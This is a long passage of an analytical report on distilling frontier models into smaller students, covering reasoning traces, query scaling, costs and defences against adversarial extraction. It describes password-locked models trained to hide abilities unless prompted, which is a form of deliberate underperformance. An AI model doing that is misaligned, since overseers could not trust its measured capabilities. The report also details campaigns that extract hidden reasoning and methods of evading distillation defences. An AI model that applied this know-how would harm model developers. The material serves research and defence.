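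Student models trained on a teacher's reasoning traces improve far more at problem-solving than the 2023 students did, so the most pessimistic conclusion, that imitation barely helps with problem-solving, has not held up. Gudibande and colleagues had used only plain fine-tuning and fairly simple ways of collecting data, and they noted that better methods might give different results.

Gains from distillation are uneven across skills. Interconnects calls them "very jagged", with the largest jumps where a lab has not yet built its own training pipeline for a skill. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which the US labs are far ahead. A lab entering that field could collect prompts, get completions from a frontier model and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. Lambert expects a great deal of work after that, including more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.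 The strongest model is not always the best teacher, and some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes frontier outputs as a good start for reasoning that needs relatively few examples, but not as the main source of Chinese labs' progress.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

A student may improve because training draws out an ability it already had, or because the teacher has added a new one. Gudibande and colleagues favoured the first explanation because they thought a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and light fine-tuning only teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. They also warned that training a student on answers it does not know could teach it to guess.

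*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) clearly shows that fine-tuning can draw out abilities a model already has. Greenblatt, Roger and their colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability completely, and sometimes other locked abilities came back too. The demonstrations could not have taught those other abilities, so the model must already have had them. However, the experimenters had hidden these abilities on purpose, and an ability that a model has never used well may be harder to draw out.

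One way to separate the two explanations is to give the untrained student many attempts at each problem. If it has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A student that succeeds only 2% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. If training only made such successes more common, the untrained student should catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows, whereas the trained student should stay ahead if training added new abilities.

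*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to a 7-billion-weight model that had learned mathematics from the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The smaller model stayed clearly ahead of its untrained version even with many attempts, which suggests that the teacher had added something, though it is less clear what. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) trained another student only on questions that the untrained model could already sometimes answer, and compared it with the DeepSeek student. The paper concluded that the important addition was new knowledge rather than new ways of reasoning.

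The test has weaknesses. With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning, so someone should check its working as well. And 256 failures do not prove that the model lacks an ability, since its chance of success may just be very small. A second check is to train another student on its own correct answers, with the same prompts and format but no teacher. If it improves as much as the first student, the teacher probably added little. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation, which may eventually make such comparisons more exact.

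For the 2023 trivia students, training seems more likely to have drawn out existing knowledge than to have added new facts. Six thousand short answers can cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia, and most of the test questions were presumably about something else. If a student improved on facts missing from those answers, it must already have contained them or become better at guessing.

How much an extractor gains from the frontier teacher depends on whether the student already has the ability. If it does, a few examples from people or from an open-weight model may be enough to elicit it. The frontier teacher then adds little that the extractor couldn't get elsewhere, unless nobody else can supply good examples. Greenblatt and Roger warn that elicitation may be unreliable without good examples, for instance when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. If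 the student lacks the knowledge altogether, a few examples will not be enough.

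## Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

A student model trained only on final answers has to work out how to reach them, while a reasoning trace shows the steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls reasoning traces a prime target for extractors. Experiments mostly support the idea that traces teach more than answers, although a student can get much of the benefit from less than the full trace.

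### One problem with and without its working

A tank holds 240 litres of water. A gardener uses a third of it, and then a quarter of the rest leaks away. How much is left? An extractor can turn a teacher's reply to this question into either of these training examples:

| Training example | Text the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 120 litres |
| With the working | A third of 240 is 80, which leaves 160. A quarter of 160 is 40, which leaves 120. The answer is 120 litres. |

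The answer alone fits several rules, including wrong ones. Halving the first number in the question also gives 120, and a student that learns this shortcut will fail when the fractions change. The working includes the intermediate value 160, which the shortcut doesn't produce, and shows that the quarter applies to the remaining water, not the full tank. A student could learn the same thing from answers alone, but it would need many more examples with different numbers.

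Writing out the working also makes the task easier. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a student that writes "120" straight away has to do both steps at once. If it writes out the working, it can do one small step at a time and use its earlier results. Students trained on traces learn to write more before they answer, and some of their improvement comes from this extra computation.

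For a question x, a trace z and an answer a, the SFT penalty splits into a term for the trace and a term for the answer:

$$-\log p_\theta(z,a \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x,z)$$

In the tank problem, the answer term is close to zero because the trace already contains 120 and the student only has to repeat it. Nearly everything the student learns comes from the trace term.

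Real traces are messier than this one and often include mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, prints a trace from an early version of R1's predecessor. The model starts to solve an equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back over its steps. A polished solution would leave this out. A student trained on the trace can learn how to recover from an error, which is useful because it will make its own.

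### What DeepSeek-R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of its January 2025 model R1, entirely by RL, with rewards for correct final answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt's reward provides about one bit of information, little more than whether the answer was right. A trace of 5,000 tokens carries around 5,000 bits at the earlier rough rate of one bit per token, although much of that concerns wording. A student model that trains on finished traces can skip most of this trial and error.

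DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, on R1's output. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study that used one of these students to detect AI-written text, cites DeepSeek's model card for the size of the training set, 800,000 curated examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the text needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens, which would be 5,000 tokens per example. It lists these scores, in percent:

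| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

MATH consists of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%.

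The gap recovered depends on what a student scored before it saw R1's traces. For the 32-billion-weight student on AIME, that score cannot have been below 0, and it was almost certainly below 47.0%. The same starting model reached 47.0% after RL without a teacher, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. These two limits give

$$\frac{72.6-0}{79.8-0} = 91\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{72.6-47.0}{79.8-47.0} = 78\%$$

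so distillation recovered between 78% and 91% of the gap. The RL result is also a useful baseline for the counterfactual gain. R1's traces were worth 25.6 points more on AIME than RL alone, though a better RL recipe would presumably have reduced this lead. On MATH, RL alone reached 91.6%, and the traces were worth only 2.7 points more.

The smallest student got much less. Even if it started from zero, it recovered at most 36% of the gap on AIME. On GPQA, it closed 19% of the distance between guessing and R1, compared with 80% for the largest student. Its MATH score was only about 10 points below the largest student's. It may have done worse on AIME than on MATH because AIME solutions are longer, so small differences in reliability add up. A student that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake in 61% of cases. At 97% per step, it will do so in only 22%.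 GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, and a small model has less room for it.

Epoch AI estimates that without R1, the students would have needed several times more pretraining computation to reach their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude more to reach their MATH scores. It finds the gap between these two estimates suspicious and warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks without being equally good in general. The RL baseline supports this caution, since it achieved much of the apparent saving on MATH without R1.

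R1 is also a favourable case for distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher, chose the examples and had every trace in full. Anyone else could choose examples and collect full traces too, because R1 shows its traces to users and DeepSeek published the weights. Customers of closed models rarely get a full trace.

### How much of the trace a student needs

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, tested how much of a trace a student can do without. They had two large open-weight models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and kept about 280,000 correct traces from each. Two other language models then rewrote every trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps. For Qwen3.5-397B, the teacher whose traces were longer, one rewriter cut the traces to 14% of their length on average and the other to 9%.

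The students then trained on the full traces, on a compressed version, or on the answers alone. These are the overall scores of three students, in percent, with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher:

| Student | Answers only | Traces cut to 9% | Traces cut to 14% | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 59.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
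| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 78.1 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

All the questions came with known correct answers, so the answer-only students could be trained without a teacher. The advantage of full traces, between 6.7 and 13.8 points, is therefore what the teacher added beyond training on public answers. Students trained on traces cut to 14% of their length kept between 45% and 84% of this advantage.

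The results in the table come from training only a small set of added weights. When Griot and colleagues retrained all of the weights, the answer-only students broke down, and two of the three kept writing until they reached the length limit on nearly every question. Their very low scores are weak evidence about the value of reasoning, so the milder training used in the table gives a fairer comparison.

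The full traces' advantage did not come from their length. The other teacher, gpt-oss-120B, wrote traces about half as long as Qwen's, yet students trained on them scored as high or higher in all seven comparisons. Some students trained on Qwen's long traces ran out of space, hitting the 8,192-token limit on up to 15.4% of questions. But it does matter which parts of a trace are kept. When the experimenters cut Qwen's traces off at the length of the shorter rewrites, the 8-billion-weight student did substantially worse than with the rewrites. Truncation hurt the larger students less.

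Compression also saves money, because students trained 2 to 7.6 times as fast on compressed traces and their own reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter, which makes them cheaper to run. An extractor who wants a cheap model for routine questions might prefer compressed traces even if the full ones were available. However, none of these students was trained further with RL, and an extractor's model probably would be.

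### What a score before reinforcement learning misses

The R1 students improved a lot when other groups trained them further with RL. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists AIME scores rising from 28.9% to 43.1% for the smallest student and from 55.5% to 69.8% for the one with 7 billion weights. The largest rose from 72.6% to 79.7%, about the same as R1's score. RL also helps models that have never seen a trace, so these numbers alone do not show that the traces made the later training more effective.

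*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why reasoning traces might teach more than answers. It found that reinforcement learning does more to improve a model's success in a single attempt, while distillation more efficiently widens the set of problems a model can solve in several attempts. The paper calls the limit of this set the reasoning boundary.

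In an invented example, half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. One student has had only RL and the other only distillation:

| Training | Success on easy problems | Success on hard problems | Score with one attempt | Score with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Distillation | 60% | 10% | 35% | 99.7% |

The RL student has the better score, but the distilled student has more to gain from further RL. In the method that DeepSeek used, the model attempts each question 16 times, and each attempt i gets a value that depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

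$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Training strengthens attempts with a positive value and weakens those with a negative one. If all 16 attempts at a question fail in the same way, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from it. A student with a 10% chance of success gets at least one correct attempt in 81% of groups of 16, compared with only 1.6% for a student with a 0.1% chance. Traces that raise a student from 0.1% to 10% on hard problems barely change its score, but they make those problems useful for RL. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues of SFT in general that a model that can solve more of the RL problems learns from harder examples, which makes the next round of training more productive.

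SFT penalizes the student most where it gives the teacher's words a low probability, so the student spreads its probability over all of the teacher's approaches, including some it cannot yet carry out well. RL rewards only success, so it shifts the student's probability toward approaches that already work and can make rare ones even rarer.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same mathematics questions. RL alone produced better single-attempt scores than distillation alone for every model but one, while the distilled models did better when allowed many attempts. For models with up to 3 billion weights, the paper also tested distillation followed by RL, which gave the best accuracy.

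DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model showed the opposite result, scoring 72.6% with distillation and 47.0% with RL. The teachers probably explain much of the difference. R1 was far stronger than its student could become through RL alone. The teachers in the other experiment had at most 14 billion weights and had learned from a similar RL run, so they could add less to what a student would learn through RL.

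A student's score before RL can therefore understate what an extractor has taken and make a defence look more effective than it is. Javaheri and colleagues showed this with a protective technique that alters a teacher's wording to make it worse training material. Right after distillation, students trained on the altered text scored lower than a student trained on the original. After RL, the difference almost disappeared for the weaker alterations, and those students still beat one trained only with RL. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which also cut the teacher's own performance by 86%.

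### Summaries in place of traces

Extractors have obtained some of the reasoning text that providers hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, begun in July 2026, to get this text. Anthropic announced in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning leaking from its platform to a tenth or less, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

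In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an experiment on how much the exact trace adds. The teacher was one of OpenAI's Astra-class models, its most capable line, working on programming and defensive-security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the teacher's exact traces and the other on the summaries that customers see. Both then received a light dose of RL and took two tests of cyber ability. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and similar software. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores, along with the number of tokens the students could use for reasoning:

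| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After RL | about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After RL | about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | about 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

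When the students had plenty of room to reason, the one trained on exact traces scored higher in every comparison. RL narrowed its lead on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8 points and widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. The summary student's 1.5% was another misleading early score, because light RL raised it to 30.6%. We would also need the score of a student given only the RL to know how much the summaries contributed to this rise.

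The result reversed at the small token budget. A student trained on long traces probably reasons at length and runs out of tokens, like the students that hit the limit in the compression study. Full traces may be a poor choice for an extractor limited to short answers.

OpenAI concludes that large numbers of exact traces, even from permitted work, teach skills that carry over to other tasks. This is plausible, though perhaps not surprising in this case, since finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its traces hidden. It tested one starting model and one training recipe, and says it will test others.

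Javaheri and colleagues got a different result in mathematics. They had obtained full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and disclosed this to the providers, so they could compare the traces with what the APIs normally return. After RL, students with at most 3 billion weights performed about equally well whether they had learned from summaries and final answers or from the full traces. In a parallel test with an open-weight teacher, the student without the full traces was behind after distillation but caught up during RL.

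The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. OpenAI used only light RL, and more of it might have closed the gap. A summary of a mathematical solution can include most of the important steps, and the final answer often repeats them. A security task may involve hundreds of small decisions, such as which file to open next or when to abandon an idea, and a summary is likely to drop many of them. Javaheri and colleagues also did more with the summaries than train on them unchanged. They expect summaries to leak enough in long coding tasks too, because a model that works in many stages produces a lot of visible text. OpenAI's experiment is a closer test of this than their own, and in it the exact traces still did better than summaries whenever the student had room to use them.

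## How the gain grows with queries, and what limits it

Researchers have trained student models on anything from a few hundred reasoning traces to more than a million. Their results show roughly how scores grow with the number of examples, as well as several limits that have little to do with that number.

### From a thousand examples to a million

Near the small end, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 traces, which they had collected from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, gave the same student 817 examples, with solutions from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and from people. At the large end, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a smaller Qwen model on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The scores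 are percentages before and after training:

| Data set | Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Several models and people | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 | 48.0 → 66.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 15.0 → 69.0 | 24.6 → 53.7 |

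The first two rows use the same starting model and exam, but the starting scores differ by 10 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts. Differences of a few points between these runs therefore mean little, but the gains are much larger. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, so the s1 student closed 70% of the gap between its starting score and Gemini's with 1,000 examples.

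Muennighoff and colleagues asked Gemini 59,029 questions to get those 1,000 examples. They dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. This selection mattered a lot, since a student trained on 1,000 random examples, without the filters for difficulty and variety, got only 36.7% on AIME. An extractor who wants the same result from 1,000 queries needs a way to recognise the useful questions before paying for the answers.

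The other 58,000 examples added almost nothing to the well-chosen 1,000. A student trained on all 59,000 solved one more AIME problem than the s1 student in the same test, did slightly better on GPQA and did slightly worse on MATH. Training it took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for the s1 student.

### Why the first examples can teach so much

Muennighoff and colleagues think the student had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples only activated an ability it already had. Their data gives this some support, since only 53.6% of the training solutions were correct according to an automatic grader. A student could hardly learn much new mathematics when nearly half the solutions are wrong, but it could learn to work at length and check its results.

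Ye and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training Qwen1.5 on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5 is an older model of the same size and design, but its pretraining included weaker material on mathematics and code. It reached 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The difference must come from what the models had learned before they saw the examples.

If this is right, it also explains why later examples add less. A student has to learn a general habit, such as checking its work, only once. After that, it gains mostly from rarer material, such as a trick for one kind of geometry problem, and each trick appears in only a few examples.

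The next table collects AIME scores from several runs with students of two sizes. The runs used different teachers and questions, so the table shows only roughly how scores grow with the number of queries.

| Examples | Student with 32 billion weights | Student with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | – |
| 17,000 | 63.3% | 14.3% |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 29.3% |
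| 800,000 | 72.6% | – |
| 1 million | – | 60.7% |
| 1.2 million | – | 69.0% |

The larger student gained 23 points from the first thousand examples and another 23 from the next 799,000, in DeepSeek's run with R1 as the teacher. The dip at 114,000 comes from a run by Ye and colleagues, who suspect the questions in that set lacked focus.

The smaller student does not show the early jump. Both students in the 17,000 row learned from a public set of R1 traces called Bespoke-Stratos. The larger one more than doubled its score. The smaller one made no progress on AIME, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, fell from 36.2% to 27.4%. With a million examples, a student of the same size reached 60.7%, so an extractor who stopped at 17,000 would have wrongly concluded that distillation does not work.

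A thousand examples therefore produce a large gain only if the student can nearly do the task already. A weaker student may need a hundred times as many to improve much, presumably because it must learn skills that the stronger one already had.

Guha and colleagues also provide numbers for a smoother estimate. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples, and scored each student on the same eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The untrained student averaged 31.2%. After 31,600 examples from QwQ-32B it averaged 44.2%, and after 1.2 million it averaged 63.3%. A curve that rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase has the form

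$$S(n) = S(n_0) + k \log_{10}\frac{n}{n_0}$$

where S(n) is the average score after n examples, $n_0$ is a smaller number of examples, and k is the gain per tenfold increase. The last two scores give k = 12. On such a curve, going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples adds 12 points for 90,000 examples, and the next 12 points take 900,000.

This k is probably too high. The runs with 31,600 examples covered one subject each, while the large run covered all three, so some of its gain came from covering more subjects. The curve must also flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. Still, Guha and colleagues saw scores rise fairly steadily as the data set grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, and they saw no sign that 1.2 million was the limit.

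### Better questions and better teachers

An extractor can often gain more by changing the questions than by asking more of them. With 31,600 examples each, the best source of programming questions gave an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Drawing on the two best sources gave a score about 5 points higher than mixing sixteen. Keeping only questions that a cheap model rated as hard, or answered at length, added another 4 to 6 points over a random choice. Since a tenfold increase in data adds 12 points, matching that last gain would take two to three times as much data.

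An extractor apparently needs neither a million original questions nor an answer key, at least in these subjects. Guha and colleagues found that asking their teacher each question 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, so their 1.2 million examples contain only about 75,000 questions. None of their methods for removing wrong answers clearly beat keeping every answer, which fits the high error rate in s1. For harder work, the questions may be the bottleneck. Lambert estimates that data sets for this stage of training typically contain around a million prompts. He thinks getting good prompts is now often the hardest part, especially when they come with an environment in which the student can later practise by RL.

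The stronger model is not always the better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 9 points on one programming test, by 8 on GPQA and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet students of QwQ-32B scored 1.9 points higher than students of R1 when they trained on programming questions, and 2.6 higher when they trained on mathematics. QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which may have made QwQ's way of writing easier for the student to imitate. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored slightly below the untrained model on average. Training on its programming answers cut the student's programming score from 17.3% to 0.5%.

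Lambert sees the same pattern more widely. The groups behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, another open project, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. This is good news for a company worried about extraction, because the most expensive model on the market is not necessarily the most useful to copy from.

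The teacher's strength still matters. Muennighoff and colleagues list two 32-billion-weight students trained on 17,000 examples each. The one that learned from R1 scored 63.3% on AIME, while the one that learned from an early version of QwQ scored 43.3%. That version of QwQ scored only 50.0% itself.

### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured quality by cross-entropy loss, the SFT penalty averaged over all tokens, so lower is better.

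The student's loss depends on its size, on the number of tokens it learns from, and on the teacher's loss:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | The student's loss after distillation |
| $L_T$ | The teacher's loss |
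| $\tilde{L}_S$ | The loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, without a teacher |
| $N_S$ | The number of weights in the student, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors |
| $D_S$ | The number of tokens the student learns from |
| $A, B, \alpha', \beta', \gamma'$ | Positive constants that set how fast size and data help |
| $c_0, c_1, d_1, f_1$ | Positive constants that set how the teacher's quality affects imitation |

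The first term is the teacher's own loss, and everything after the plus sign is a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket of the penalty shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more tokens. The factors in front of that bracket grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through the teacher's loss. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

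A stronger teacher therefore has two opposite effects. In an invented example, a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student falls short by 0.2, so the student's loss is 2.6. With a better teacher, whose loss is 2.2, the same student falls short by 0.5 and ends up at 2.7. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the student's predictions moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved, and at some point the student got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well the student learns as well as on its size, and the best teacher for a larger student is a stronger one.

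Ordinary training also caught up with distillation when the student had enough data or computation. Distillation was more efficient only up to a threshold, which grew with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. For an extractor, the teacher already exists, since someone else has paid for it.

The formula only partly applies to API extraction. Busbridge and colleagues gave every student the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which an API customer does not get. Their students also started from random weights, while an extractor starts from a capable model. And the formula predicts loss on web text, which poorly predicts how many AIME problems a student will solve. The formula therefore can't be expected to give a useful number for a frontier model. The general pattern is more likely to hold, with diminishing returns from data, a limit set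 by the student's size, and some risk from using a teacher too far ahead of the student.

### Small students and long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found something like a capacity gap in students that learn from text alone. They trained students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. In one comparison, the solutions were either long traces from a reasoning model or short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. In the other, they came from a teacher with 72 billion weights or one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for the Qwen students, in percent:

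| Weights in the student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did worse with long traces than with short ones. Students with 7 billion or more did better with long traces, and the largest gained almost 14 points from them. Llama students behaved similarly. The size of the teacher mattered less, but the two smallest Qwen students learned more from the smaller teacher.

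Small models' trouble with long traces may come partly from a lack of knowledge rather than from size itself. A 1.5-billion-weight model specialised for mathematics had much less trouble with them than a general model of the same size. Mixing long and short traces also helped the 3-billion-weight student, which averaged 45.9% when a fifth of its examples were long and the rest short, better than with either kind alone.

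More examples might close some of this gap. In Griot and colleagues' compression experiment, a student with 0.8 billion weights did better with full traces than with shortened ones, but it was a newer model and had about 280,000 traces to learn from. With 7,500 traces, a small student may learn the style of long reasoning before it can benefit from it. Li and colleagues found that training most changed the probability of words such as "wait" and "but".

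This is a minor obstacle for most commercial extractors, because they want a large student model anyway. It matters more to someone who wants a model that runs on a phone.

### Lost abilities, rare facts and unfamiliar tests

Training on another model's text can damage abilities unrelated to the training questions. A student that learns from a different model's replies to everyday requests can lose much of its skill at hard mathematics, sometimes even when the other model is stronger. It tends to keep its score on multiple-choice exams, where it answers with a single token without reasoning at length. Most likely, the student has started to reason in the other model's style, which it handles badly. The ability is still there, since a little further training on text the student wrote before it learned from the other model usually restores most of what it lost.

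The damage can therefore be easy to repair, but an extractor who tests only the skill they wanted to copy could miss it. When Ye and colleagues trained their student on 114,000 traces from R1, its AIME score rose from 16.5% to 50.2%, but its score on elementary mathematics in Chinese fell from 56.7% to 39.0%, and its score on China's college entrance exam fell from 72.1% to 63.2%. Training on 100,000 worked solutions from another source lowered the student's scores on all ten of their tests. Training on the 817 chosen examples raised all ten scores, although the examples included no Chinese problems.

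Guha and colleagues set aside four tests until they had settled their recipe. On one of these, the 2025 edition of AIME, their student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. It also made large gains on another mathematics competition and on newer programming problems. Its AIME 2025 score was lower than its 69.0% on the 2024 edition, which had helped to guide the recipe, but the untrained student had also scored lower on the 2025 problems. The skill carried over to new problems of a familiar type.

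The fourth test was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The student's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples. Both scores are low enough to be mostly guesswork, so the fall means little. But even this much training on reasoning did not improve the score on a test that depends heavily on specialist knowledge.

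Rare facts are hard to transfer because they seldom come up. A fact that appears once in 10 million answers has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000, and a 9.5% chance in a million. Even if it does appear, the student model may not learn it from a single example. An extractor who knows which facts are missing can ask for them directly. This works for a product catalogue or the documentation of a programming library, but works badly for the scattered knowledge of a large model, because nobody has a list of it.

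### What a million queries cost

The price of an extraction depends mainly on how much text the teacher writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the same prices for OpenAI's competing model. Suppose an extractor sends prompts of 500 tokens and pays for 8,000 tokens of output each time:

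| | 10,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 80 million | 8 billion |
| Output cost at $40 per million | $3,200 | $320,000 |
| Input cost at $8 per million | $40 | $4,000 |
| Total | $3,240 | $324,000 |

An extractor that can wait for results could pay less. Anthropic charged half price for batched requests to its previous generation of models, and the same discount here would cut the larger bill to $162,000. A cheaper teacher would also lower the bill. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so the 8 billion tokens would cost $80,000.

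Hiding the reasoning traces, however, raises the price of visible text as well as lowering its quality. If customers could read only about 14% of the output, as in OpenAI's sample response, 8,000 tokens would include about 1,100 tokens of visible text, and a training set with 8,000 visible tokens per example would cost around $2.3 million. This estimate is weak because it relies on one short sample.

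The selection in s1 would be affordable too. Traces of 8,000 tokens each for all 59,000 questions would cost about $19,000 at Fable 5.2's price. Someone who had picked the thousand good questions in advance would pay $320.

These sums are small next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. A well-funded company could afford the queries even at $2.3 million, and a single researcher could afford ten thousand queries. Long programming tasks would cost more, with an agent that writes 80,000 tokens per task costing ten times as much. The sums exclude the cost of training runs, staff and failed attempts.

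### Where more queries stop helping

More queries can fill gaps in coverage. They also average out the randomness of sampled text and give a weaker student model enough examples to learn from. The 7-billion-weight model needed somewhere between 17,000 and a million. More queries can add facts too, but only slowly, because each fact rarely comes up unless the extractor knows what to ask.

The student's size also limits the gain. In the formula of Busbridge and colleagues, the data term $B/D_S^{\beta'}$ goes to zero as the number of tokens grows, but the size term $A/N_S^{\alpha'}$ does not change. Even with unlimited text from the teacher, the student would fall short by an amount that only a larger student, or perhaps a more suitable teacher, could reduce. The exact amount is unknown for reasoning tasks, but DeepSeek's smallest student scored far below its largest on AIME after training on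 the same kind of data.

A bad match between teacher and student is also hard to fix by adding data, because more of the same text would probably only reinforce a style the student cannot use. Shorter traces, a different teacher or some of the student's own writing work better, and all are cheap.

The teacher's ability also limits imitation. A student can sometimes beat its teacher on a test, but fine-tuning doesn't train it to go much further, and each tenfold increase in data raises the student's score less as it approaches the teacher's. An extractor at that point would do better to spend the next $300,000 on a larger student or on RL.

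## Using the stronger model as a grader, task writer and engineer

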